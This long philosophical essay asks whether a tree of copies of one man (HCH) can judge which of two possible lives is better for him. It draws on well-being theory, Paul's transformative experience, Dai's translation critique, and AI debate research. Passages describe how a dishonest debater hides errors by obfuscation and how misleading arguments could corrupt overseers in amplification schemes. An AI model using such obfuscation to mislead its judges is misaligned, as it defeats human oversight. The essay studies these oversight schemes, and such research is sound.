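The root copy of Hugh may still feel that the early happiness at home deserves more weight than the formula gives it. In hiring, he should ignore that feeling, because researchers have checked such exceptions against what the applicants later did, and the judges' special insights added little or nothing. But no later event can show that he was right to make an exception for a life. His feeling might be the same inconsistency that makes interviews unreliable, or he might have noticed a relation between the years that no fixed set of weights could express.

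He also has little chance to improve with practice. In a chapter of Sutherland's *Transforming Conservation* (2022), Wintle and colleagues explain that weather forecasters and chess players judge well because their tasks are fairly regular and they soon learn whether they were right. When the truth can't yet be known, it is nearly impossible to show whose judgment is best. They recommend using experts for questions of fact and keeping questions of value separate. This is sound advice for Hugh's tree when the question is whether two people were close, but it can't settle how much closeness matters.

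The part of the hiring research that applies here is consistency, because Hugh can test it without knowing the right answer. He can give the same ten reports to several root copies and see how far their verdicts differ. If the verdicts differ widely, at least some are wrong about what Hugh values, though a formula that made all the copies agree could still be wrong.

Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony proposed a compromise for business decisions, the mediating assessments protocol. Before studying a case, the decision-makers choose a handful of things to assess. They score each one separately on its own evidence. They discuss the case as a whole only after all the scores are in, and they don't have to follow the average.

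Kahneman had tried something similar in the 1950s, when he redesigned the Israeli army's interviews for recruits. Interviewers scored six traits one at a time. They complained that he was turning them into robots, so he also let them close their eyes at the end, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give an overall score. The six scores together predicted a recruit's performance much better than the old interviews had, and the overall score did about as well.

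HCH fits the first half of this protocol very well. A copy who judges only how happy Alex felt, and reads only the record of his lifetime, can't mark him down for a scandal after his death. The second half fits less well, because the army interviewers had spent time with the recruit before they closed their eyes, while the root copy knows the life only from other people's reports. His impression therefore has much less to add.

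### When the judgment is the well-being

So far we have assumed that a judgment about a life can be right or wrong. Life-satisfaction theories hold that a person's well-being consists in her own judgment of how her life is going overall. Plant, in *Life satisfaction and its discontents*, traces their appeal to the idea that each person decides what makes her life go well. He describes an artist who is poor, rejected and miserable but firmly believes that her life goes better as a painter than it would as an accountant. Life-satisfaction theories imply that her life does go better as a painter, because she believes it does.

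A tree's judgment can't replace hers. If the copies read about her poverty and conclude that accountancy would be better, they haven't found a mistake, because her well-being depends on her own judgment. Even if they agree with her, they have only predicted that judgment. Diener, Lucas and Oishi (2018) draw a related distinction between the ingredients of a good life, such as close relationships, and a person's evaluation of her life. The ingredients may predict the evaluation but aren't part of it. Most of what the copies report about Hugh's two lives concerns ingredients.

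The Satisfaction with Life Scale asks people directly about their lives as a whole for a practical reason. In a 1985 passage quoted on Replication Index, its developers explain that people value things like health and energy differently, so adding up satisfaction with each would miss what a particular person cares about. A tree can avoid this problem by using Hugh's own weights, but according to the theory, even perfectly chosen weights would give only a forecast of his judgment.

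A forecast would still be useful to Hugh at thirty, since he hasn't lived either life yet. But he would have to decide which judgment to forecast. Plant describes someone who was very satisfied with his life as a hard-partying student, but who later became rather puritanical and concluded that his life had been going badly then. The man abroad might likewise despair of his life at forty-five and be proud of it at seventy. Some versions of the theory count the judgment a person would make if he considered the matter, even if he never does. A tree might help work out what that judgment would be, but its answer would need the same defence as an ideal advisor's.

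Plant himself rejects these theories and leans towards hedonism. If he is right, the painter can be wrong about her own life, and copies who added up her days accurately could show her the mistake.

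## Can a written report of what a life is like stand in for living it?

To add up the painter's days correctly, a copy would have to know what they were like for her, but he has only a written record. Every copy in Hugh's tree is in this position. He reads about a stretch of a life, perhaps tries to imagine it, and writes a short answer for the copy above. Railton asked for more. His advisor judges from a standpoint "fully and vividly informed about himself and his circumstances", in a phrase Shemmer quotes. The "vividly" requirement is a problem for HCH.

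Vividness is partly a matter of attention. A smoker may know the figures for lung cancer and ignore them until she visits a friend who is dying of it. She learns nothing new about the risk from the visit, but she now gives it the weight it deserves. Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by having her go over the relevant facts repeatedly and vividly. Good writing can also make people attend to facts, so a copy who has only reports is at no great disadvantage in this respect.

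But vividness can also mean knowing what something is like. *On the limits of idealized values* lists "vivid imaginative acquaintance" with the facts separately from access to them, and people often have access to facts without this acquaintance. A woman deaf from birth can master acoustics and still not know how a cello sounds. If the lives open to Hugh contain things as foreign to him as the sound of a cello is to her, his copies may read every word about those lives and still miss what matters in them.

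### Sobel's argument

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that nobody could be informed in the way that full-information accounts require. To say which life would be better for a person, an ideal advisor has to know what each life would be like to live. Either someone describes the lives to her (the report model) or she lives them herself (the experiential model).

The report model fails if some lives can be evaluated only by someone who has experienced them. Sobel defends that claim and also argues that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another without bias. In an essay setting out Sobel's objections, the LessWrong user crazy88 and a co-author treat these two claims as the foundation of his case against the experiential model.

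In the serial version, the advisor lives the lives one after another and remembers each as she goes on to the next. *Phenomenal Well-Being* (Campbell, 2006) gives an example of the problem with this. If many of her possible lives include November 1963, the news that President Kennedy is dead will shock her only the first time. In every later life she remembers having heard it before, so she no longer has the experience that the person living that life would have. The same problem would arise with first love and a long wait for exam results.

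The amnesia version removes this problem because the advisor forgets each life before she begins the next, and gets all the memories back at the end. Sobel replies that suddenly remembering a life is very different from living it. If one of the lives was a nun's, the woman who now remembers it alongside a gambler's and a surgeon's no longer has the nun's outlook, and she may be unable to see in those years what the nun saw. She might also go mad. We could stipulate that she stays sane, but crazy88 and the co-author suggest that perhaps nobody similar enough to the original person to speak for her would stay sane through the process.

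Sobel has two further objections. An advisor used to such knowledge and experience might see her ordinary self as we would see ourselves after a severe brain injury, and conclude that her ordinary self would be better off dead. She would judge this by contrast with her own condition, even if the ordinary life was good. People's outlooks also change, so a woman would have one advisor at twenty and another at fifty, and the two may disagree. Picking one looks arbitrary, while combining them requires some way of weighing one against the other.

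Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's underlying diagnosis that the limits a full-information account removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". On this view, a person who could know every life from the inside would have lost some of what she needs to prefer one of them.

How good the argument is depends on what we ask the advisor to judge. Campbell asks the advisor to report only how satisfying each life felt. She lives a life without remembering that she is anyone else, then wakes as if from a dream that she recalls perfectly. She compares the lives two at a time, giving a life two points for a win and one for a tie. If she can't tell whether X or Y was more satisfying, or whether Y or Z was, but clearly finds X more satisfying than Z, then X scores 3, Y scores 2 and Z scores 1. Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), worried that repetition might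 leave an advisor bored or bitter, but Campbell answers that with amnesia each repetition is like the first time. Campbell also expects different advisors to agree, because how satisfying a life felt is a fact about that life.

This seems right about how a life would feel. If Hugh cared only about that, Sobel's objections to the amnesia version would lose most of their force. But Railton's advisor has to say what she would want for her ordinary self, all things considered, and that depends on her outlook when the memories return. Campbell recognises this difference, pointing out that the most satisfying life open to someone might be a serial killer's, which most advisors would not want for their ordinary selves.

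### Amnesia without the recovery

HCH avoids the problem with the serial version. In his later paper, Sobel compares idealising an advisor to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the testers cleanse people's palates between flavours, make sure they are equally hungry and vary the order. Hugh's tree has these controls built in. Each copy starts as Hugh at thirty and reads about one stretch of one life. He doesn't need amnesia, because he never had any memory of the stretches that other copies have read.

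No copy will go mad from having lived a thousand lives, and none will look down on Hugh, since every copy is as limited as he is. The tree gives a single verdict, but only because whoever set it up chose Hugh at thirty. A tree built from copies of Hugh at sixty might favor the other life, and HCH gives us no way to decide which tree's verdict to accept.

However, HCH lacks the last step of the amnesia version, in which the judge recovers her memories. Suppose a copy spends his day imagining one year of the life abroad, and by evening he feels he knows what it was like. He writes his answer and ends, and nobody ever recovers his memory of that day. Campbell's judge remembers both of the lives she is comparing, but a copy of Hugh who compares two years has only a report of each. So however a copy spends his day, the tree relies on the report model whenever one copy uses another's answer. A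 day of imagining is also a poor substitute for a year of living, which no copy has time for.

People can sometimes retain a conclusion without remembering the experiences that led to it. *Self-Knowledge of an Amnesic Patient* (Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom, 1996) describes W.J., who temporarily lost access to her memories of events after a head injury. She judged her own character traits during the amnesia and again after it had passed, and her answers were consistent. Evidently she could know what she was like without recalling the events that had shown it. This is mildly encouraging for HCH, but unlike a copy who receives a report, W.J. had lived through the events behind her conclusions.

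Crazy88 and the co-author suggest keeping more of the experience by simulating many versions of a person, developed along different paths, and letting them vote and trade with one another as a parliament. Each member would know a life from the inside, which no copy of Hugh does. But Crazy88 and the co-author concede that no member would have the experience to compare his own life with all the others. He might therefore overvalue or undervalue parts of his own.

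### One winter abroad

To see what the joins cost, we can follow one report up the tree. A copy near the bottom gets forty pages of diary from the life abroad, covering the winter when Hugh is forty-one. His second business has failed. He rents a room over a bakery, wakes at four when the ovens start, and is ashamed to telephone his sister. Yet the diary is oddly cheerful. The copy spends the afternoon trying to imagine that winter and finds, to his surprise, that he envies the man. He writes:

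"He was poor, lonely and embarrassed, but he felt free, a bit like the summer after I left school, only steadier. I wouldn't have guessed this, and I can't describe it well."

The copy above him, who is responsible for the whole year, has three other seasons to fit in, and writes that it was a hard year, worst in winter, with a sense of freedom that partly made up for it. The copy responsible for the forties reads ten such answers and reports a difficult decade with some compensations, improving towards the end. The copy who compares the forties of the two lives tells the root copy that the life at home is better.

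Nobody made a mistake, and every summary is fair to the one below it, but the first copy didn't pass on the feeling itself. The next copy left out the summer after school and the first copy's surprise, the one after that called the freedom a "compensation", and the root copy heard nothing of it. The surprise may be the worst loss, because it was a sign that the ordinary words for that winter would mislead anyone who hadn't read the diary, and the copies above then used those words.

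Most of this loss is avoidable. Each bottom copy could write 250 words on one season. Fifty years have 200 seasons, so one life would take 50,000 words and two lives 100,000. The root copy could read that in a day if the copies in between forwarded the reports unread. He would then read about the freedom, the surprise and the summer after school in the first copy's own words. He would still miss whatever the first copy felt but failed to put into words.

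The remark about the summer after school would mean little to a stranger, but every copy of Hugh remembers that summer. The writer can refer to the shared memory and say how the new feeling differs, without having to describe the feeling in full. Copies of Hugh can therefore tell each other much more in a few words than most people can, provided that the new experience resembles something in Hugh's first thirty years.

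Where a report doesn't stand in for living the life, a problem that Shemmer raises for Railton becomes serious. He argues that what a fully informed self could reasonably want for a person is limited by what it can reliably convey to him. In his example, the informed self goes through a religious conversion that the evidence permits but doesn't require. The informed self now thinks the ordinary self should convert too, but merely hearing this gives the ordinary self no good reason to do so. Similarly, a copy who spends his day reading the diary of a Hugh who enters a monastery might be won over and report this to the copy above him. The copy above knows that the first copy is sane, is Hugh, and had the same opinions as him that morning, which is a better reason for trust than most converts can offer. He still doesn't know whether the first copy saw something true or was merely swayed by eight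 hours of persuasive reading.

### A billion copies and no parents

L. A. Paul has argued that this kind of pointing cannot convey some experiences. In *Transformative Experience* (2014) she calls an experience epistemically transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned otherwise, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about. One of Paul's examples is an offer to become a vampire, where friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that no human can understand why. Another is having a first child. The standard theory of rational choice requires people to assign a value to each possible outcome. Paul doubts that they can do this for outcomes they can't imagine, especially those that would also change the preferences they would use to judge them.

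Suppose that in the life at home Hugh becomes a father at thirty-three. At thirty he has no children, so none of the more than a billion copies in his tree is a parent. If Paul is right that a childless man can't know what fatherhood would be like for him, consulting more copies of Hugh won't help.

One reply is that he can ask people who know. Elizabeth Harman has defended relying on testimony in such cases, and Hugh's tree has an unusually good witness in Hugh the father. We assumed that the tree holds a complete record of both lives, including the letters he writes at fifty. If he says that he would not give up those years for anything, a childless copy can quote him. The copies would have to be more careful with other people's testimony. People born with a disability often report higher well-being than people who acquire one, so besides knowing whether a witness has lived a way of life,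 they also need to know how he came to it.

Paul uses the vampire case to answer the appeal to testimony. The new vampires are sincere, but the change that made them love their lives also gave them the tastes by which they judge those lives. Similarly, Hugh at fifty may be glad he had children partly because having them turned him into someone who would be. His testimony still has some worth, because most of what people value came to them through some change they didn't choose, and they don't discount it for that reason. But even if the letter is entirely accurate about how he will feel, Hugh at thirty may still wonder whether to be guided by it.

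Paul proposes a different basis for choosing. A person can ask whether she wants to discover what the new life is like and who she would become in it. Hugh's root copy could answer that without consulting anybody, since it concerns only what he wants now. But Hugh asked the tree a different question. A man may be eager to find out what a life is like and still be worse off for having lived it. Hugh's two lives also both contain plenty to discover.

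Other critics think that Paul exaggerates how foreign such experiences are. The philosopher Amy Kind argues that people can imagine an unfamiliar experience by combining and altering parts of familiar ones. Hugh has looked after a younger cousin, lain awake worrying about a friend and loved a dog. Together, these experiences give him some idea of fatherhood. Campbell has a useful technique for comparing very different kinds of experience. To compare a Thai meal with an hour of playing catch with his son, he imagines the meal getting gradually worse, with a hair in the dish, a bad-tempered waiter and too much spice, until the game is obviously more satisfying. Copies could do something similar with the life at home, taking away one good thing after another until Hugh would clearly rather go abroad. But this method measures the gap between two experiences that the judge already understands,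 so a childless man can't use it to learn how good fatherhood is.

### Forecasting the response

The best defence of HCH is that a report doesn't have to reproduce a feeling. A colour-blind man can buy ripe tomatoes if a friend tells him which ones are red. In the same way, the root copy doesn't need to know what the winter over the bakery was like, provided that someone can reliably tell him how he would respond if he did know. On a full-information account, that response determines Hugh's good, and the vivid knowledge matters only because it produces the response. Copies lower in the tree can pass the response up in a sentence, which they can't do with a feeling.

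The friend can see colours, though, while the copies have never been fathers, so it is less clear that they can make the forecast. For some experiences they clearly can. Hugh knows that he would hate to share a bedroom with four strangers, because he hated sharing one with two. For less familiar experiences, the copies can look at how people similar to Hugh have responded, and there is evidence that this works better than imagining the experience. In *The Surprising Power of Neighborly Advice* (2009), Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had women predict how much they would enjoy a short speed date. Women who learned only how much another woman, a stranger to them, had enjoyed her date with the man made more accurate predictions than women who saw his profile and photograph.

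A five-minute date is very different from a life, but the result is relevant to how copies should spend their day. The copy who imagined the winter abroad and envied the man may have learned more about himself than about the man. He would have done better to find the passages where the diarist says how he felt and send those up the tree. If the copies do this, much of the tree's information about what the lives are like comes from the people who lived them, and Paul's objection that no copy has had the experience matters less.

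The defence is weakest on the question Hugh asked, which is which life is better. Answering it means forecasting the response he would have if he knew both lives from the inside. The father never lived abroad and the man abroad never had children, so neither man's diary records a response to both lives. No stranger can supply one either, since nobody has lived two lives. The copies can still extrapolate from smaller cases, such as people who emigrated late or returned home after many years. But their forecast can be correct only if there is a fact about what a fully informed Hugh would prefer. That is doubtful if Sobel has shown that nobody could be fully informed about both lives and still be in a position to choose between them.

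One solution is to lower the standard for how informed a preference must be. Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, rejects theories that appeal to what people would prefer with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities. He defends theories that appeal to the preferences people can actually form from accurate information and careful judgment. Being informed is then a matter of degree, and how much a person needs to know may vary with the choice. A tree could meet this standard by telling Hugh what each life contains, what he says about it while living it, and how people who made similar choices felt later.

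Even so, the root copy may not be able to decide from the reports. Suppose he asks for the last letter from each life. The father, at seventy-eight, writes that he wouldn't exchange his life for any other, and so does the man abroad. Both letters are sincere, and the copies have forwarded them word for word. The root copy now knows how he would feel about each life after living it, but he still has to choose between them at thirty, having lived neither.

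## What can a person no longer do when shown only a small piece?

Hugh may know things about judging lives that he can't put into words, and his tree could lose them even if every report in it were perfect. Wei Dai, a persistent critic of Christiano's proposals, made this point with an example about translation.

A woman who knows French and English can translate a sentence as soon as she reads it. She learned this from thousands of examples and can't state most of the rules she follows. Wei Dai (2018), in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, compares this sort of knowledge to the connection weights deep inside a neural network. She can use it only when she is given the kind of input she learned from, a sentence in its context. If a tree gives one copy of her a noun and another copy a verb, neither can use what she knows about sentences, and each does about as well as a pocket dictionary.

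Christiano accepts this in *Universality and security amplification*, where he proposes to keep splitting tasks even though "we will lose certain abilities." The tree may end up knowing no French and able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. To compensate, he would let it learn from outside sources, including human experts, and keep a record of what it learns. Dai replies that the expert would face the same problem. A whole passage may corrupt her, which is the danger Christiano hoped to avoid by splitting, but if the tree shows her only fragments, she can't use what she knows either.

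In the comments on Dai's post, Christiano sketched how copies might translate piece by piece. One copy divides the sentence in two in every possible way, others list the plausible meanings of each half, and others judge which meanings fit together. Dai offered a sentence with two readings, about undisciplined children who couldn't sit still. Christiano thought the copies would have to go much deeper to find the second reading, perhaps by searching a large database of usage. They might not know to look, because people with a shallow grasp of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous.

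Judging a life may be similar. Hugh might finish a biography convinced that the man wasted his gifts, although no page says so and he can't point to the passage that convinced him. If each of his copies reads only one page, none will form that conviction. A factual mistake is different, because another copy may be able to correct it. If Hugh writes home from abroad that business is splendid a week after his company fails, a copy who reads only that letter will report a success, but a copy with the bank statements can correct that report. When every report is accurate but the response to the whole is missing, no document would correct the mistake.

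The same problem affects policies. A commenter on Dai's post, zhukeepa, describes an awkward man who went on dates carrying slips of paper with clever replies and read from them when he was stuck. It is easy to tell him to stop, but much harder to explain what is wrong with it in a way that would prevent the next mistake of the same kind. Hugh may likewise recognise a bad way of treating friends whenever he sees a full case of it, but still be unable to give his copies a rule for finding others.

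### Ten words at a time

How much a tree loses depends on its bandwidth, which is how much information one copy may take in at once. William Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, distinguishes two kinds of overseer, his word for the person whose copies make up the tree. A high-bandwidth overseer has between fifteen minutes and a day, and may read as much as he can in that time. Hugh's copies have been high-bandwidth so far. A low-bandwidth overseer may read only messages from a fixed, finite set. He can pass longer material on to other copies, but he can't read it himself.

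Christiano proposed the narrow version for security. He worries that some message, such as a clever but misleading argument, might turn a copy against the purpose of the tree. The copy won over by a monk's diary is a mild example. Consulting ten copies doesn't help if all ten fall for the same argument, and a corrupted copy can pass the argument on to others. Christiano hopes that if the tree keeps splitting its material, the pieces will eventually be too simple to corrupt anybody.

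Christiano also estimated how simple the messages would need to be. Someone who writes a test question every thirty seconds, forty hours a week, produces about 200,000 in a year, and ten people produce two million. If they look for harmful questions, they might find them ten to a thousand times as often as by chance, so they could reasonably vouch for 100 million random questions. Christiano would feel fairly safe with a set of 10⁸ possible messages and fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, but he doesn't know where between those sizes problems would start.

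A choice among 10⁸ messages carries about 27 bits of information, which Saunders calculates is roughly ten words of ordinary English or six pixels of a coarse grey picture. Even the unsafe figure, 10³⁰, allows about 38 words. A life story of 100,000 words therefore has to be cut into at least 10,000 pieces, and in practice more, because the question has to fit into the ten words too. "Went abroad, failed for years, succeeded late, died content, unmarried" is already ten words, which leaves no room for a question about the man.

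### Two men with the same tree

Saunders points out that a table of answers could replace a low-bandwidth overseer. Someone could show Hugh every permitted message once, record his answers, and then run the tree from the table without him. At thirty seconds a message, answering them all would take Hugh about 400 working years.

This suggests an argument against judging lives in such a tree. Neither Saunders nor Dai states it in this form; it is reconstructed from the table and the translator. Suppose Hugh has a double called Hugo.

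1. Hugh and Hugo give the same answer to every message in the permitted set.
2. After reading both lives in full, Hugh thinks the life abroad is better and Hugo thinks the life at home is better.
3. The copies at the bottom of the two trees receive the same messages, so they give the same answers. The copies above them then receive the same messages too, and so on up to the root.
4. The two trees therefore give the same verdict, and it is wrong about at least one of the men.

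Such a pair is logically possible. If each answer also comes from a set of 10⁸, the whole table holds about 2.7 billion bits. There are around 10⁸⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible life stories of 100,000 words, and a verdict of good or bad on each takes one bit, so the table is too small to determine all the verdicts. But people's verdicts aren't arbitrary. A man uses the same brain to answer the short questions and to judge the lives, so two men who agree on 100 million short questions might also agree about nearly every life. Nobody has tested this. The argument also takes a man's response to the whole life as the standard. If Hugh and Hugo differ only because Hugo ignores how long a happy life lasted, the tree's verdict may be better than his.

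A defender of the tree can reply that answering a short question may require a man to predict his response to the whole. "Would you prefer late success to early happiness?" is only eight words, but if Hugh and Hugo can foresee that they would disagree, they will answer it differently, and the first step of the argument fails.

The reply works for any preference that Hugh can foresee from a short description, but it is less clear that it works for the two particular lives he asked about. In the comments on Dai's post, Saunders explains that a translator who sees one word can imagine sentences in which it would be ambiguous, but she never learns whether any of them is the actual sentence, so she gives the same answer for every text that contains the word. A copy of Hugh can do a little better, because other copies in the tree can follow up on what he says. If he says that he would mind an early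 decline unless the man had made his peace with it, they can find out whether the man had. Christiano expects a tree to describe values in this way, by stating what someone mostly cares about in a given situation and what would change that, with pointers to long explanations of each term.

This can continue for as long as Hugh can name the next condition. But it leaves out the responses that would surprise him, and such surprises do happen. Even Kahneman was wrong about how people would respond to the two versions of Jen's life. People may be better at predicting their own responses than other people's, but Hugh has never read two complete lives, so he has little to base a prediction on. There are therefore probably fewer pairs like Hugh and Hugo than the counting suggests, though there may well be some.

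Outside sources offer a better solution. Suppose the tree has a file of Hugh's reactions to every biography he has read. Hugo's file will be different, so the two trees no longer start with the same material and can reach different verdicts. The copies would then work like an editor who learns a reader's taste from the books he has liked. Dai would object that somebody had to show Hugh whole books to make the file, but the risk from ordinary biographies seems small. Dai's other complaint about outside sources is harder to answer. If the verdicts depend mostly on the file, it isn't clear why anyone should consult a tree of copies when they could train a program on the file directly.

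### Pixels and flashes of insight

Christiano's evidence that splitting loses less than Dai fears comes from a game about pictures, which Saunders quotes. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what a picture shows. One says it shows a cat, because it has pointed ears. If the other disagrees, the first makes a simpler claim, such as that two lines meeting at 60 degrees roughly separate the left ear from the background. The dispute narrows to a single pixel, which the judge may look at. Christiano played three rounds and believes the honest debater can win quite easily. He concludes that a tree could reverse these steps to get from the pixels to the cat. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training AI systems through similar debates, with a person as the judge.

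The game depends on somebody being able to say what makes a cat look different from a dog. But people can tell two similar faces apart without knowing how, and in such cases the honest debater may have no simpler claim to offer.

Part of the game also works for lives. Suppose one debater says the life abroad is better because the failure led to the success, and the other denies that it did. They can narrow this disagreement down to one conversation, and then to a line in the diary that a copy can read. If they agree about every line but still disagree about whether the success redeemed the failure, they can ask Hugh whether he cares that one led to the other, which he can answer in seconds. Short judgments of value can therefore replace the pixels for any consideration that somebody can name, but nothing can replace the pixels when the value of a life shows only in Hugh's response to the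 whole life.

Rafael Harth points out in *Intuition* that HCH always includes one step that nobody splits. After a copy gets his answers, he has to use them to solve his own problem in his head. Harth denies that intuition is a special kind of thinking. A mathematician who feels that a conjecture is true may call this intuition, but he stops calling it that if he finds a proof two minutes later, even though the proof can't be what first convinced him. According to Harth, people speak of intuition when they can't explain a result afterwards, but they are unaware of most of their brain's work whether or not they can explain the result. He uses "primitives" for what a brain can do in what seems to its owner like a single step. Most people have a primitive for predicting where a thrown ball will land, and chess professionals have many for judging how promising a position is.

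The copies in a tree must either learn new primitives or manage with the ones they have. Learning a new one usually takes talent and practice, often thousands of hours of it, and each copy has only a day. Harth suggests starting with someone who is already an expert, though the tree can't add much to what she knows.

All of this applies to values. Hugh at thirty has seen few lives from beginning to end, and a hospice nurse of sixty probably has a better sense of how they go wrong. But Hugh has some ability to judge a life he reads about, and a copy can use that ability without splitting it up if he can see enough of that life. So Harth's account is a serious problem for a tree that works with ten words at a time, but a much smaller one for a root copy who can read all day.

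The usual example of a primitive that other people lack is the insight of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan. A friend asked him about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The numbers to the left of one house have the same sum as the numbers to its right, and the problem is to find that house's number and n. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that solved the whole class of such problems, and said the answer had come to his mind.

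A tree could easily answer the friend's question. If 451 copies each try one possible number of houses, one will find that on a street of 288 houses, the numbers on either side of house 204 each add up to 20,706. It is much less obvious how the tree would find the continued fraction. In *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, Alex Zhu (2019) thinks explicit step-by-step reasoning is enough to check Ramanujan's results, but doubts it could reproduce the insight behind them. Zhu was testing an idea from Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality*, that a system for answering questions might be better informed than any simpler process it examines. A commenter guessed that the tree would have to work out how a mind like Ramanujan's operates and then reason the same way, which could take far more work than the original reasoning did.

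In mathematics, copies who lack the insight behind a result can still check its proof. They can even learn to trust a source of hunches after proving its earlier hunches correct. When a life strikes Hugh as wasted, the copies have no proof to check, and he has no record of earlier verdicts on lives that turned out to be true. On this point, the case for HCH is weaker for values than for mathematics.

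### Letting a copy see more

One remedy is to let the copies live longer. At 250 words a minute, two records of four million words each take about 530 hours to read, or 67 eight-hour working days. A root copy with six months could read both lives and have plenty of time left to think. Giving the extra time only to the root copy would add almost nothing to the billion days of work in the tree. But many passages in those eight million words might change him, and when he finishes he may no longer want what Hugh wanted at the start. More time also makes him more like an ideal advisor, with less need for his copies.

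Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* describes other remedies. A copy can leave notes for a successor, who takes over where he stopped. With pointers, a later copy can open whichever page of a diary he needs. In strong HCH, a copy can also go back to one he has already consulted and ask another question. This would have helped with the winter over the bakery if the root copy had thought to ask the copy who had read the diary whether anything in it surprised him.

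Continuing an exchange removes the protection of low bandwidth if the copy remembers earlier messages, because ten thousand short ones add up to a life story, and he is as easy to corrupt as if he had read it in one sitting. If he forgets them, he still can't consider more than ten words at a time.

Ought notes that a tree with pointers can in principle carry out any computation, including a simulation of Hugh's brain as it reads both lives. Each copy would do a small calculation without knowing its purpose. But a low-bandwidth tree would first need a complete description of Hugh's brain. His answers to short questions don't provide one, and extra computing power can't make up for the missing information.

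Ought also warns that a tree may fail without anybody noticing, because each copy acts sensibly on what he sees and no one sees the whole tree. It suggests letting copies inspect a record of the entire tree, but admits that this will be difficult, probably for the same reasons it is hard to solve any complex problem in small pieces.

A more promising remedy is for the root copy to read both lives in condensed form, at 50,000 words each. Dai's own argument supports this. His translator needs whole sentences because she learned from whole sentences. People learn to judge lives from obituaries, novels, biographies and what their friends tell them, all of which leave out nearly everything. Nobody learns from records of four million words, so a short book about a life is close to the kind of input Hugh needs to judge one.

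However, 50,000 words are only one eightieth of the record, and the copies who select them can't be sure what would have mattered to someone who had read the rest. Hugh could have several groups of copies prepare separate versions and give each version to a different root copy. If the verdicts differ, the selection matters and he should distrust all of them. Agreement would be reassuring, but less so than agreement among strangers, because copies of one man are likely to overlook the same things.

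### What a debate can guarantee

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) examines what two competing AI systems can prove to a person who sees very little of their argument. It models human judgment as a black box that answers yes-or-no questions up to a certain length. A long piece of reasoning may consult this judgment at many steps. When the two systems disagree about the result, they narrow the dispute to one step, and a person judges only that step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the number of questions a person must answer stays the same however long the reasoning is. The honest system also doesn't have to do much more work than solving the problem would take. If an AI system drafts a contract, for example, a human rater needs to read only a small, fixed number of sentences from it.

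The systems must be able to write out reasoning that people could have checked in full, given enough time. So it must be possible to build the right answer from human judgments about questions short enough for the judge to read. If the value of a life shows only in Hugh's response to the whole life, no combination of short judgments can produce that value, and the theorem helps him only if a single question is long enough to contain the life.

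The theorem fixes the number of questions but allows them to be long, and the judge's work grows in proportion to their length. So Hugh could read both condensed lives as one question, while the debaters argue about whether the condensing was fair. A debater who thinks an important passage is missing would produce it, and a fresh copy of Hugh would read the account with that passage restored. If his verdict changed, the omission mattered. This would catch a missing letter or a missing friend, but probably not a quality such as tenderness, if it is spread so thinly over thousands of pages that no single passage shows it.

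In debates that split a question repeatedly, a dishonest debater can also divide an easy question into parts so difficult that his opponent knows there is a mistake somewhere but can't find it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules to address this. One system, the prover, splits its claim into parts, and the other, the estimator, gives each part a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low. If neither system can locate a flaw, the estimator wins, so a prover gains nothing by hiding its mistakes. An honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover while using a comparable amount of computation. A 2026 revision corrected an error in the main theorem.

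An honest prover can count on winning only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. Suppose it claims that a man was loyal because he stood by his friends on all forty occasions when doing so required a sacrifice. If the probability that he stood by them is 99% on each occasion, independently of the others, the probability that he did so on all forty is 67%. If the estimator puts each probability at 97%, the total falls to 30%. The prover may be unable to show that 97% is too low, so it can lose even if the man was loyal.

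Brown-Cohen and colleagues think this caution is reasonable, because people should be suspicious of conclusions that depend on the exact way many rough judgments combine. The caution does little harm when two lives are almost equally good, since Hugh then loses little by choosing either. It is more troublesome for judgments like the one about loyalty, where one occasion out of forty can change what all the others mean.

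## What happened when people judged a text piece by piece?

The theorems about debate assume that once a dispute has narrowed to one small question, a person can answer it. Ought tested this assumption in a trial it reported in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. William Saunders, who calculated how little a low-bandwidth copy can read, ran the trial with four colleagues. Their judges had to decide whether claims about film reviews were true, without seeing the reviews.

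### One step at a time

An expert read a randomly chosen Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it whose truth or falsehood was at least 90% certain. One claim was that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert then built the best case for the claim, whether or not it was true, from smaller claims and quotes. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes as evidence against each step.

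Ought calls the result a claim tree. At depth 0 it is just the claim. At depth 1 the claim rests directly on quotes, and at depth 2 it rests on subclaims, each with its own quotes. Each judge saw only one step. Some estimated how likely the main claim was if all its subclaims were true, and others estimated how likely one subclaim was given its quotes. A judge of quotes typically saw 200 characters in favour and 200 against, about seventy words in all, from a review that might run to more than 800 words.

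At least four people judged each step. To combine their estimates, the researchers picked a percentile, such as the 25th, and passed the step if the estimate at that percentile was above a threshold. For example, estimates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% have a 25th percentile of 17.5%, so the step would fail at a threshold of 50%. A claim counted as true only if every step in its tree passed. Unlike decision-makers in the mediating assessments protocol, nobody formed an overall impression at the end.

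The researchers analysed 49 trees, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones, and collected 2,722 judgments. In the table, precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that the method accepted.

| What the judges worked from | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone (depth 0) | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| The claim and quotes (depth 1) | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
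| The claim, subclaims and quotes (depth 2) | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 |

At depth 2, the method rejected 24 of the 25 false claims but accepted only 10 of the 24 true ones. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51.

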